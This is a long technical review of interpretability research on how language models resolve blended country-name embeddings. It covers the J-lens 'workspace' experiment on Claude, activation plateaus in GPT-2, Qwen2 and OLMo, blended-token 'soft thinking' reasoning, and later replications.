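Gurnee and colleagues report results for only 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes the boundaries between the blocks look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual. *JLence*, an independent reproduction on small open models, also found three zones.

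A bigger worry is that all of these statistics come from the J-lens itself. The averaged matrix relates each layer to the end of the network, and the early layers are far from the end. They may contain content that the model could put into words, but in a form the J-lens can't read. One piece of evidence avoids this problem, because the researchers calculated it from the model's weights alone. Around the start of the band, MLP neurons' output directions connect to the attention layers somewhat more strongly than random directions do, but this stops soon afterward. The experiment with mixed inputs is another check, since its main measure doesn't use the J-lens.

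### Sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences

The researchers chose sixteen pairs of countries whose names are single tokens, so that each blend needs only one mixed embedding. They put each blend into forty ordinary sentences, which makes 640 combinations. For each combination, they varied α from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation at the blended position in 25 layers, spaced about four percentage points of the model's depth apart.

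Causal masking prevents words after the blend from affecting this activation. In "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the words before the blend make a destination likely but give little evidence of which one, so nearly all the evidence comes from the blend itself. The sentence may still slightly favor one of the two countries if people write more often about wanting to visit it.

For each combination and layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the projection share. In the early layers, this share roughly followed α. From about L38 on, it was close to 0 or 1 over most of the range of α and flipped between them at a threshold. The flip stayed about as sharp in all later layers.

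The threshold differed between trials, so the researchers plotted α relative to each trial's own threshold. This is the right way to show how steep the individual curves are, but the plot no longer shows how much the thresholds vary.

They also tracked the J-lens rank of the higher-ranked of the two countries. In the first layers, neither country ranked high, even when the input was pure. A few layers later, a country ranked high for pure inputs but not for ambiguous ones, and by L38 one ranked high even for the most ambiguous blends. In the layers where a country was among the top 25 words, the projection share along the two countries' J-lens vectors flipped much as the whole activation did.

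For each prompt, the researchers measured the transition width both along the two countries' J-lens vectors and in the part of the activation outside the J-space, which they obtained by removing the sixteen strongest J-lens vectors at each position. Both widths were large in the early layers and fell steeply between about L21 and L42. The J-space width was somewhat smaller throughout and reached its lowest level at an earlier layer.

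Finally, for each pair of countries, they found the α at which the response was most evenly balanced on average and plotted the projection shares of the individual trials at that α. In the early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5, as expected if the activation just reflected the blend. About halfway through the network, most shares in the J-space part were near 0 or 1, while many of those outside the J-space were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace band, the shares in both parts formed two clusters, though the J-space clusters remained more distinct.

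### Is a fifth of the network abrupt?

Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote their first draft before this analysis, describe the result as a quick transition to an all-or-none representation. By L38 the response changes steeply with the input, but it is less clear how sudden the transition is across layers. The width falls steeply over about a fifth of the network, or five steps between recorded layers.

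Suppose the width falls from 0.80 to 0.05 over those five steps. It would do so if it shrank by about 43% at each step, without any one layer at which the selection takes place. The medians give some evidence for a gradual process of this kind. If each prompt's width dropped from 0.80 to 0.05 in a single step, but at a different depth for each prompt, the median would stay at 0.80 until half the prompts had dropped and then fall to 0.05 all at once. A median that declines over several recorded layers suggests that the typical prompt sharpens in stages. (This assumes that the prompts start and end at similar widths.)

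But sharpening in stages is compatible with a selection that is all-or-none from the start, because the original embedding remains in the residual stream, where its own share is always α. Imagine that the layers add a component in a perpendicular direction, and that this component switches completely from B to A at α = 0.5. If the two countries are 1 unit apart in the embedding and s units apart in the added component, then

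projection share = (α + s² × switch) / (1 + s²)

where "switch" is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. The width then depends only on how large the added component is:

| Size of the switched component (s) | Transition width |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0 |

In this invented case, the selection is perfectly sharp from the start, and the width falls only because the selected part grows. Likewise, the fall between L21 and L42 could show the depth at which a selection comes to dominate the activation, and the selection itself might begin earlier in a small part of the activation. One could test this by measuring the width of what each layer adds, before it is added to the running total.

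Leftover embedding might also help explain why the J-space part sharpens sooner. If most of this embedding lies outside the two countries' J-lens directions, it will dilute the switch only in the rest of the activation. The comparison is uneven in any case, because the J-space part has only two directions while the rest has nearly all the activation's dimensions.

Another possible explanation is that the J-space part separates the countries first because of how the J-lens picks its directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) shows that the lens favors directions that act like leading Lyapunov modes, the directions along which small differences grow fastest as a system runs. A slight advantage for one country may grow fastest along these directions. However, the J-lens at a given layer measures that layer's effects on later layers, whereas any sharpening seen there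 must come from earlier layers. The explanation therefore works only if differences grow along similar directions in the earlier and later layers.

Much of the sharpening happens before the workspace band. Of the six recorded layers from L21 to L42, four come before L38. Gurnee and colleagues say that the interpretation "solidifies" at the workspace onset, which describes the end of the process better than its beginning. Perhaps the early layers largely identify the country, and the workspace receives a nearly finished result. Or perhaps the workspace starts before L38 and the J-lens fails to detect it, a possibility the researchers leave open. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does support the researchers' claim that something changes in this part of the network whether or not one looks through the J-lens.

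### How a steep curve produces two clusters

Steep curves produce the two clusters at the most ambiguous α whenever the thresholds differ enough between sentences, so the clusters are not a separate finding. The difference required depends on the transition width.

Assume that the share follows an S-shaped logistic curve around each sentence's threshold θ, with transition width w:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.39(α − θ)/w))

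The constant 4.39 makes w the distance over which the share rises from 10% to 90%. An input 0.1 above the threshold has a share of about 0.6 if w is 0.8, and nearly 1 if w is 0.05. The table shows the results for four invented sentences that all receive the same half-and-half blend.

| Sentence's threshold | Width 0.8 | Width 0.2 | Width 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
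| 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The blend and the thresholds are the same in every column, and only the steepness changes. The shares gather around 0.5 at a width of 0.8, as they do in Claude's early layers, and form two clusters at a width of 0.05, as they do in its later layers.

There is an exact condition for this. If the thresholds follow a bell curve centered on the chosen α, with a standard deviation of σ, the shares have two peaks when

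(4.39 / w) × σ > √2

The thresholds have to be spread by more than about a third of the transition width. At a width of 0.8, σ has to exceed 0.26, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 1, but at a width of 0.05 it only has to exceed 0.016. So even if the sentences made very little difference to the threshold, two clusters would eventually appear as the curves became steeper.

Cell biologists have run into the same problem with populations of cells, which correspond to the forty sentences in Claude's case. When exposed to a signal, some cells may respond strongly and others hardly at all, and researchers have generally taken this to mean that each cell contains a switch or something close to one. Birtwistle, Rauch and colleagues (2012), in *Emergence of bimodal cell population responses*, found that a model with graded responses in single cells could also produce two groups, because cells differ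 in how much of the relevant proteins they contain. *Dynamic hydrogen peroxide levels reveal a rate-dependent sensitivity in B-cell lymphoma signaling* uses a condition of the same form as the one above, multiplying the steepness of the cells' response by the spread of their thresholds, and credits it to Dobrzynski and colleagues. Two of the three proteins it examined met the condition.

The condition can also explain why many shares outside the J-space are still near 0.5 around the middle of the network, even though the width there has already fallen steeply by L42. The remaining width may still be large compared with the spread of the thresholds. The J-space part has a smaller width, so we would expect it to form two clusters first even if its thresholds were no more spread out.

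So the clusters are mostly a consequence of the steepness and of the differences between sentences. They still rule out the possibility that every late activation sits halfway between the two countries. They also suggest that the context breaks near-ties, as it would in a model that uses every available hint. Gurnee and colleagues chose α separately for each pair of countries, so differences between pairs can't account for much of the spread, and the sentences are the obvious remaining source.

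The clusters can't rule out a halfway state. If the layers compute continuous functions, the share must pass through every value between 0 and 1 as α rises, so for each sentence and layer, some value of α leaves the activation exactly halfway. If the researchers had used each sentence's own threshold instead of one α per pair, every share would have been 0.5 by definition, producing a single peak at every depth. Here, "all-or-none" can only mean that intermediate responses occur over a very narrow range of α. Measuring the width of that range would require very small steps of α around each threshold.

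### Neither country, both, or something off the line

A share of 0.5 is itself ambiguous. Suppose that the activation represents country A with strength p and country B with strength q, along perpendicular directions of equal length. Pure A has strengths (1, 0) and pure B has (0, 1). The projection share then works out to

share = (1 + p − q) / 2

The share depends only on the difference between the two countries' strengths. It is 0.5 whether both countries are at full strength or both are absent. A share of 0.9 could mean that A is present at strength 0.8 and B is absent, or that A is at full strength and B is at 0.2. Because B is still present in the second case, a share near 1 doesn't prove that the losing country has disappeared.

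The J-lens ranks partly resolve this. By L38, at least one country appears in the J-lens even for the most ambiguous blends, so the later layers don't simply lose both. In earlier layers, where a country appears for pure inputs but not for ambiguous ones, a share near 0.5 may mean that both countries are only weakly represented, at least in a form the J-lens can detect. The researchers plotted only the higher of the two ranks, but the lower one would show directly whether the other country is still present.

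The projection share also doesn't measure anything off the line between the two pure activations. For instance, the network might have a direction that represents an unclear word, which a blend would activate but neither pure country would. Later layers could use this direction to detect that the input was ambiguous.

Two more measurements would test for this. The first is the distance between the blend's activation and the nearest pure activation, divided by the distance between the two pure activations. This ratio should be close to zero if the model has fully settled. The second is how well a decoder can recover α from late activations whose share is already near 1. If it can distinguish a blend with 70% of A from one with 90%, information about the mixture has survived the apparent selection. The decoder would have to work on sentences and country pairs it wasn't trained on, since it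 might otherwise just learn the peculiarities of its training examples.

### A smudged word or a word with two meanings

No text can produce a blended embedding, so none occurred in the model's training. A blend is also shorter than a normal embedding if the originals point in different directions. For example, the average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 29% shorter than either. We therefore can't assume that the model processes a blend as it would a word with two meanings.

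The input may be more like a smudged word that could be either "France" or "China". The early layers would then first have to identify the token, whereas with "bank" the token is certain and only its meaning is open. A network might be very good at mapping an odd vector to the nearest familiar token and still carry both meanings of "bank" through many layers. The sharp switching in the experiment may therefore come from word identification alone, which seems to me the most important limit on what we can conclude from it about ambiguity in general.

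Country names may also be an unusually favorable choice. Elsewhere in their study, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens vectors of different kinds of words and checked whether Claude's answers changed to match. The swap worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words, probably because activations at country names align more closely with the corresponding J-lens vectors. Blends of two numbers might therefore produce a much weaker switch in the J-space, even if the rest of the activation settled on one number just as sharply. Since most of an activation lies outside the J-space, the result for the whole activation could hold for other kinds of words even if the J-space result does not.

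### What recording alone can't establish

The researchers set the blended input and recorded the resulting activations, but they did not intervene during the selection. The recordings therefore can't show which attention or MLP layers favor one country over the other, or whether the J-space part causes the rest of the activation to settle on the same country. The J-space part sharpens sooner than the rest, which would be expected if it were the cause, but also if it only displayed the result more clearly.

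The recordings also cover only the position of the blended word. If the text went on to ask for the country's capital, Claude might answer for the country its activation had settled on, or it might use information about the blend that the projection share missed. The first outcome is plausible because several kinds of answers followed the J-space in the exchange of "France" for "China". But that exchange replaced one ordinary country name with another, and the input was not ambiguous.

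An intervention could directly test whether the J-space helps select a reading or only reflects the selection. At a layer between L21 and L42, one could take a blend just on the A side of its threshold and shift only its J-space component toward B. If the rest of the activation then settled on B in later layers, the J-space would be helping to make the selection. If the J-space component returned to A instead, something outside the J-space would be determining the selection.

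Gurnee and colleagues used a similar control for reasoning. They took questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as working out which country the question is about, and replaced the representation of that step with another. Swapping the part outside the J-space changed the answer to match in 28% of trials. This fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-space contents fixed, so most of the effect had passed through the J-space. The same procedure could be applied to a blend near its threshold, and would show whether the rest of the network can settle on one country while the J-space is held at the other.

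## Mixed inputs in other language models

Sharp switching is weak evidence for a workspace if layered networks generally produce it, and many seem to. In 2024, two years before the Claude experiment, researchers studying a different question began gradually moving activations in small open models away from those produced by one text, often toward those produced by another. The output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly.

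### Flat regions with steep borders

In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) started from the premise that networks seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. The directions for different concepts must then overlap, so each active concept adds a little noise to the others. This noise would build up if the layers didn't suppress it, so an activation that the model itself produces should lie in a region where small disturbances make little difference.

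Researchers took activations from near the start of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, as it processed ten-token snippets of web text, and rotated them by increasing angles in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This plateau was missing when they started from randomly generated vectors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from plausible parts also lack plateaus. The parts came from a sparse autoencoder, a program that learns to break each activation down into a few components. The flat regions therefore seem to surround the activations that real text produces, and a vector can resemble one of these activations without having a flat region around it.

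It is less clear why the plateaus exist. One commenter on the interim report objected that any working model that represents concepts as directions would give similar results, even without overlapping concepts. Heimersheim replied that some form of error correction still seemed necessary. He also warned that the plateaus might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unfamiliar activations. He later lost confidence in a companion result about which directions the model is most sensitive to.

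The closest precedent for the country blends is *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024). They ran two prompts through a model and recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer. They then reran the first prompt with A replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved from its original value. They used three Qwen2 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion.

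Janiak and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen2 model mixtures of two prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As the mixture shifted from one prompt to the other, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. Two other pairs with dissimilar endings behaved the same way. But for three pairs with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers concluded that dissimilar texts occupy separate "stable regions", while similar ones share a region.

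Claude switches sharply between two countries in the same sentence, although by that rule one might expect them to share a region, since "My sister has always wanted to visit France" and the same sentence about China probably continue in much the same way. Model size may explain this. In the larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. The Claude study also measured activations in the middle of the network, where those for the two countries can be far apart even if the next word is a period in both sentences.

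### Size and training

To see whether these six pairs were typical, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books. They measured the steepest slope of each pair's curve and took the median over all pairs. The median rose with model size in both families. Because they measured each slope before combining the pairs, the increase can't come from jumps lining up at the same α in larger models.

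Training had a similar effect. The curves were close to straight in OLMo models with random weights and grew steeper as the models processed more text. They stopped steepening earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The researchers also mapped two-dimensional slices of the activation space, coloring each point by how similar its output was to the outputs of three real activations. Before training, the colors blended smoothly. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the maps showed patches of solid color with narrow borders, and a few patches seemed to have split in two.

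As an activation crossed one border in Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates, which let signals through or hold them back, changed sign. A border therefore does not correspond to a single neuron switching on. Either something coordinates these changes, or a few early changes cause many later ones.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, "with a notable exception of Gemma". They don't explain the exception, but it means that training a transformer on text does not guarantee steep borders at the output. Still, the pattern is common enough in the other models that a steep curve in Claude would have been a reasonable guess even without a theory of workspaces.

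### How small gains add up

Most of these measurements compare an early layer with the end of the network, so we can't tell from them whether the switch happens in one layer or gradually over many. A simple calculation shows that many layers can produce it together. Suppose each layer moves the projection share 1.5 times as far from the midpoint of 0.5, until the share reaches 0 or 1. A blend with α = 0.6 starts 0.1 above the midpoint, so the next layer puts it at 0.65 and the one after that at about 0.73. Each layer also divides the transition width by 1.5.

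| Layers passed | Transition width | Share for α = 0.52 | Share for α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five layers gradually shrink the width from 0.80 to about 0.11. The blend with α = 0.52 moves by only 0.13 over those five layers, then by 0.35 over the next three. Every layer applies the same rule, but someone who tracked only this blend might conclude that the network settles on a reading between the fifth and eighth layers.

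The gain per layer can be much smaller in deep networks. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, 31 of them after the point where Janiak and colleagues replaced the activation. A gain of less than 1.05 in each of those 31 layers would be enough to bring the width to 0.2. If each of the five recorded steps in Claude covered three layers, a gain of only about 1.20 per layer would reduce the width from 0.80 to 0.05.

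Depth alone could therefore make larger models steeper. OLMo-1B has 16 layers and OLMo-7B has 32. But the two larger Qwen2 models both have 28 layers, and a model's depth does not change during training, so the gain per layer must also be able to grow.

A layer can't achieve this by amplifying everything, since that would also move the pure inputs apart and leave the share unchanged. The share has to go from 0 to 1 as α does, so its average slope is always 1. If it has a steep border in the middle, it has to be flatter on either side.

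The calculation also makes a prediction that could distinguish shared sharpening from a decision at one layer. With a gain of g per layer, a blend settles completely after about

n = ln(0.5 / |α − 0.5|) / ln g

layers. When g is 1.5, halving a blend's distance from the midpoint delays it by about 1.7 layers. If one layer made the whole selection, nearly all blends would settle there together. The J-lens ranks in Claude, where pure inputs yielded a high-ranking country a few layers before ambiguous ones did, look more like the staggered pattern. But they measure how well the lens can read a country, which may improve with depth for other reasons.

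### Sharpening layer by layer in GPT-2 Large

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle (2025) looked for the layers that produce plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. He took pairs of texts that differ only in the last token, gradually blended that token's activation in one text into its activation in the other, and recorded the effect at every later layer instead of only at the output. For pairs with a plateau, each successive layer made the flat parts of the curve flatter and the border between them steeper. When he started the blend later in the network and recorded only at the last layer, the curves became smoother.

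Both results suggest that the number of layers between the blend and the recording matters most. Shinkle checked this by keeping that number fixed and moving the blend and the recording together through the network. Sharpening occurred at every position, though the earlier layers contributed relatively more. This is close to the toy calculation, with a gain that declines with depth. Janiak and colleagues had found a compatible result in Qwen2-1.5B, where blending after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

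Claude's curve sharpens mostly between about L21 and L42 and then stops, while GPT-2 Large shows no such window. If the comparison holds up, the steepness of Claude's curve is ordinary, but the concentration of the sharpening in a fifth of the network needs explaining. The sharpening may only appear to stop, since any further sharpening is invisible once the width is smaller than the spacing between the tested values of α. The comparison is also limited because Shinkle uses a distance measure rather than the projection share, and he shows examples from one model rather than a survey.

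### Attention, MLPs and normalization

A transformer layer has three obvious sources of gain: attention, the MLP, and the normalization of the vector that each of them receives.

Attention uses a softmax to turn scores into weights, which set how much is copied from each earlier position. With two positions and a score difference of d, the weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If d rises evenly from −10 for pure B to 10 for pure A, the weight goes from 10% to 90% over a range of only 0.22 in α. An attention layer could therefore copy quite different information for two nearly identical blends.

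MLPs can do something similar within one position. Many use a function that stays at or near zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises. Take two such neurons that read the share x and combine them as follows:

output = 5 × max(0, x − 0.4) − 5 × max(0, x − 0.6)

The output is 0 for x up to 0.4 and 1 for x from 0.6, with a straight ramp in between. Its width is 0.16, a fifth of the original. The next layer receives a less steep signal because the residual stream also still contains the old one.

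Normalization rescales vectors to a standard length, and blends start out shorter than that. It stretches an even blend of two perpendicular vectors by a factor of 1.41, along with small differences near the midpoint. The effect on the whole curve is modest. For perpendicular vectors, rescaling reduces the width from 0.80 to 0.69. Normalizing again has no further effect because the vector already has the standard length.

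Shinkle's experiments suggest that the MLPs produce the plateaus. He froze the output of either the attention or the MLP part of each layer at its average over all the blends, so it could no longer vary with the mixture. Freezing attention changed the curves only a little, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus entirely. In the discussion below the post, he says he would have considered attention a plausible source because of the softmax, but did not find that it produced the plateaus in real models.

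Two other measurements support this. The MLPs' outputs were most sensitive to their inputs where the curve was steepest, and this peak in sensitivity became narrower in deeper layers. The narrowing is partly automatic, because most blends have moved away from the border by then. More neurons per unit of distance also switched between positive and negative output at the border than elsewhere.

To test whether plateaus depend on normalization, Shinkle used a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without it, and got almost identical curves. So plateaus don't require normalization. It may still contribute to them in ordinary models, since the modified model started out with normalization and its MLPs may have learned to perform the same function during fine-tuning. Shinkle also used an interpolation method that kept the blends from becoming unusually short. This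 removes the initial stretch, which Claude's blends would still have because they are plain weighted averages.

These findings cover only one older model and a blend at the last position. Attention may matter more when other words favor one reading, because only attention can carry information from those words to the blend. Freezing attention in a sentence that favors neither reading would not reveal this.

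### Suddenness from layer to layer

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) measured how suddenly information appears across a model's layers, rather than varying the input as the studies above do. He trained a simple classifier at each layer to recover properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical, fitted an S-shaped curve to its accuracy across the layers, and used the curve's steepness, β, as an index of ignition. The models included GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2, as well as Mamba, a language model without attention.

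The index averaged 130.0 for standard transformers and 68.7 for Mamba. Rahbar had predicted that it would also rise with model size and with the strength of the input, which he varied by masking words or adding noise, but neither prediction held. This does not contradict the finding that larger models have steeper borders, since a response can change steeply as the input changes without changing suddenly from one layer to the next.

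The index itself is hard to interpret, though. By Rahbar's conversion, a transition is 4.39/β layers wide, so the average β of 113.1 for real data corresponds to about 0.04 layers, and the average of 11.8 for shuffled labels corresponds to 0.37. A network can't do anything in a fraction of a layer. Such values arise when accuracy jumps between two neighboring layers, and beyond that point a larger β gives no further information about the network. Rahbar did exclude the fits that hit the upper limit, which widened the gap between transformers and Mamba, but this doesn't remove the problem. The index also tracks only one fact becoming readable, so a network could pass the test while keeping two readings of an ambiguous word equally readable throughout.

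### A full stop that could be a decimal point

A small amateur experiment on GPT-2 used a natural ambiguity instead of two unrelated texts. After "The temperature was 98.", the full stop may end the sentence or introduce a decimal. GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.883 to a digit coming next. The experimenter used eight example texts, four for each use of the full stop, to estimate a direction that separates the two uses, and pushed the activation along it at layer 3 of 12.

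A push of 20 units toward the sentence-end reading lowered the probability of a digit only to 0.878, while a push of 30 lowered it to 0.001. The final softmax can exaggerate such jumps, but it doesn't explain this one, because the jump also appears in log odds, which undo the softmax's compression at the extremes. The first 20 units lowered the log odds of a digit by about 0.05, and the next 10 lowered them by about 8.9. None of 100 random directions had a comparable effect.

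The required push ranged from 13 to 30 units across six prompts. The same kind of variation in thresholds helps produce two clusters in Claude. Moving from the sentence-end reading to the decimal reading took about four times as large a push as the reverse, on four prompts in each direction. The author reports that the main findings also hold in Pythia-160M, a similarly small model.

Someone without a background in the field completed this very small experiment in about a week with the help of AI assistants. It doesn't show how the network resolves the ambiguity on its own. The number had already made the decimal reading far more likely before any push, and the experiment measured how hard that reading was to override. The same approach gave no clear result for words such as "bat" and "bank". That may be due to the method, but it is consistent with the worry that sharp switching is better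 evidence of how a network identifies a token than of how it chooses between the token's meanings.

### Blended tokens during reasoning

In all these experiments the blend is a laboratory device. Some reasoning methods feed blends to a model as part of its normal work. Ordinarily a language model reasons by choosing one token, adding it to the text and continuing from there, and the alternatives it considered are lost. "Soft thinking" keeps them by feeding back a weighted average of the candidate tokens' embeddings:

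soft input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

Here e₁ to eₖ are the embeddings of the k most likely tokens and p₁ to pₖ are their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. With two tokens, this is the method that Gurnee and colleagues used for countries. It is meant to let the model explore several lines of reasoning at once.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, found that a language model given a blend of tokens as input mostly follows the strongest one. They had the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and collected predictions from nearly a million steps. At steps where the input was a real blend, they compared the model's next prediction with its predictions from the strongest token alone and from the runner-up alone. The prediction from the blend was usually almost identical to the one from the strongest token,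 and it often had almost nothing in common with the one from the runner-up.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks because many natural blends are lopsided. If one token makes up 95% of the input, even a network that responds proportionally will behave much as it would for that token alone. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They selected steps at which the two leading tokens produced very different predictions, and set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. They then applied the logit lens at every layer and counted how many of the top words for each single token also appeared among the top words for the blend.

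In the first two or three layers, words associated with both tokens became more prominent. After that, the stronger token's share rose steadily to 100%, while the weaker one's declined but did not reach zero. Wu and colleagues attribute the remainder to words that appear in both lists. If the switch followed a logistic curve with its threshold at 0.5, a 60% blend would reach a share of 0.9 only if the curve's width were 0.2 or less. The result therefore suggests a curve nearly as steep as Claude's, though a count of shared words is a much cruder measure than the projection share. The brief early rise of both tokens is the least certain part of the result, because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers.

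Because the response is steep, the model follows the strongest token in a blend. Its next blend then contains mostly continuations of that token, and the alternatives disappear from the reasoning. Wu and colleagues call this the "Greedy Pitfall", after greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely token. The average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming show how soft thinking compares with ordinary reasoning.

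| Model | Random choice of token | Always the likeliest token | Blended tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.57 | 72.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 82.64 | 80.06 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 76.85 | 79.21 |

Blends did worse than random choice in all three models. In the DeepSeek model, they scored about the same as greedy decoding, as the explanation predicts. The other two models fit the explanation less well, because blends did worse than greedy decoding in one and better in the other. Comparing the texts supports the explanation more directly, because the sequence of strongest tokens in soft thinking resembled greedy output much more closely than ordinary random output did.

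Wu and colleagues got better scores by adding random noise to the token weights before blending. The noise can change which token has the largest weight, and so which path the model takes. This restores variety between runs, but within a run the model may still follow one path at a time.

However, the weaker tokens in a blend can have small effects that matter after many steps. Soft thinking starts close to the greedy text and gradually drifts away from it, and at some steps the blend leads to a different continuation than the strongest token alone would. A projection share of 0.98 in a single activation would not rule out such small effects.

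### When several possibilities last

Other researchers expect blends to let a model pursue several possibilities at once, which Wu and colleagues did not find. Hao and colleagues, who developed the Coconut method in 2024, suggested that a model reasoning in continuous vectors can keep diverse possibilities open. Several theoretical papers in 2025 described how such a model could search many branches in parallel. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this work but say it still lacked empirical evidence.

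A proof that a network could carry several branches is compatible with finding that QwQ-32B doesn't. The blends in Claude and QwQ-32B are evidence only about whether ordinary training leads a network to hold two possibilities, not about whether its architecture can. To a model trained on ordinary text, a blend is like a smudged word, and it is sensible to treat it as the nearer token. If training instead rewarded a network for using blends as sets of options, treating them this way would destroy useful information.

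It also matters whether the possibilities compete. In a maze search, the sum of the vectors for "the left corridor" and "the right corridor" can represent the set of places one might have reached, and a later layer can test each for an exit. The activation at the position of a single country name is different, because the sister in the sentence wants to visit one place. A network could keep sets of options intact and still settle on one option when two tokens compete for the same position.

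Language models can keep several possibilities open when predicting the next word. Suppose a prompt contains some examples of translation into French and some into German, with nothing to indicate which should come next. The best prediction is split between a French and a German word, so the network has to keep both tasks available up to the output. Experiments with blended tokens put the possibilities in the input and test whether they survive, whereas here the possibilities are in the answer, and ordinary training directly rewards the model for preserving them.

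Some evidence suggests that competing candidates coexist inside models on ordinary text. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked several models which currency "the boot-shaped country" used before 2002. One of them, Ouro-2.6B, which passes its activations through the same 48 layers four times, correctly answered the Italian lira. Wang and Reid broke its activations down into J-lens vectors and counted how often each word appeared. The wrong answer "euro" peaked in the second loop and then fell from 259 occurrences to 188, while "Italy", the step toward the right answer, rose from 177 to 390. "Euro" was therefore still common when the model produced its answer.

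These totals cover all positions and many layers, so "euro" and "Italy" may have been in different activations. They are also compatible, since Italy adopted the euro. The count is best treated as a reason not to assume that a model with a settled answer no longer represents anything else.

A related result from Qwen3.6-27B suggests that a model can drop unused alternatives late in its processing. On a prompt about sport, words for related topics that the model never wrote appeared 123 times in its middle layers and not at all in the last eight of its 64 layers, while the words it did write remained. Only components above a strength cutoff were counted, so the unwritten words may have weakened rather than vanished.

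### Which replications repeated the test

Several groups have fitted the J-lens to open models since the Claude study appeared, but most did not repeat the experiment with mixed inputs. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, includes a replication that he and two students carried out on Qwen 3.6 27B. They found a weak but positive effect when they swapped the concept the model was about to report, and had moderate success in getting it to hold a concept in mind on request. The arrangement of J-lens vectors again divided the layers into blocks, though less cleanly than in Claude. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because they made an error or because the model is weaker. They list no experiments with blended embeddings.

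*JLence* reproduced five of the six findings it covers on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, but again none of the six involves blends. Replacing "France" with "China" worked on several facts at once. In the largest model, Gemma-2-9b, it also changed the answer about Germany's capital to "Beijing", so the edit seems to have affected European countries in general. In such a model, the J-lens directions for two European countries might be too similar for the lens to read a blend of them clearly. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle published ready-made lenses for five Gemma 4 and Qwen models, with data on trivia questions, invented entities and hidden emotions. Anyone could use these to run the mixed-input test without fitting a new lens.

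Wang and Reid come closest to repeating the Claude study. They reimplemented eleven families of its experiments, including one they call ignition, which measures a 10–90% transition width. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, Ouro and Huginn-0125, which runs a core of four layers sixteen times. The width was 0.10 in Qwen, 0.55 in Ouro and 0.76 in Huginn. If they measured width in α, as the Claude study did, Huginn's response was barely steeper than a proportional one, which would have a width of 0.80. Wang and Reid report no ignition in Huginn within the range where their lens can read the model.

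So Qwen switches sharply, as Claude does. Its workspace is also at a similar depth, between about L38 and L75 according to Wang and Reid. The other two models reuse their layers but switched less sharply than Qwen, which doesn't. This is the reverse of what one might expect from workspace theory, which attributes ignition to activity that circulates repeatedly through the same neurons.

Size may be responsible. Qwen has roughly eight to ten times as many parameters as the looped models, and steepness grows with size in Qwen2 and OLMo. Training may also matter. A version of Ouro with the same architecture but further training on about 8.3 million examples, many of them worked reasoning, had a width of 0.20 instead of 0.55. Wang and Reid treat this as a lead rather than a conclusion because it rests on a single condition.

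Their control is more troubling, because scrambling the test made Ouro's switch sharper. The width was 0.24 in the scrambled version, less than half the width in the real one. After the further training, the scrambled version was again sharper, at 0.12 against 0.20. If a narrow width indicated that meaningful content was entering a workspace, scrambling should have made the switch more gradual. So, at least in Ouro, a narrow width doesn't show that the model has settled on a concept, and Qwen's width of 0.10 may not show it either. If layers generally amplify differences, that would explain why the models switch on scrambled material at all, but not why Ouro switches more sharply on it.

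Another of their experiments is relevant to whether a change to the J-space would last. They replaced one concept in Ouro's activations with another, such as one country with another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of trials when they enforced the replacement in every loop after the first, but in only 21% when they did so in the second loop alone. When the second-loop replacement failed to change the answer, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop and then dropped to 44 by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

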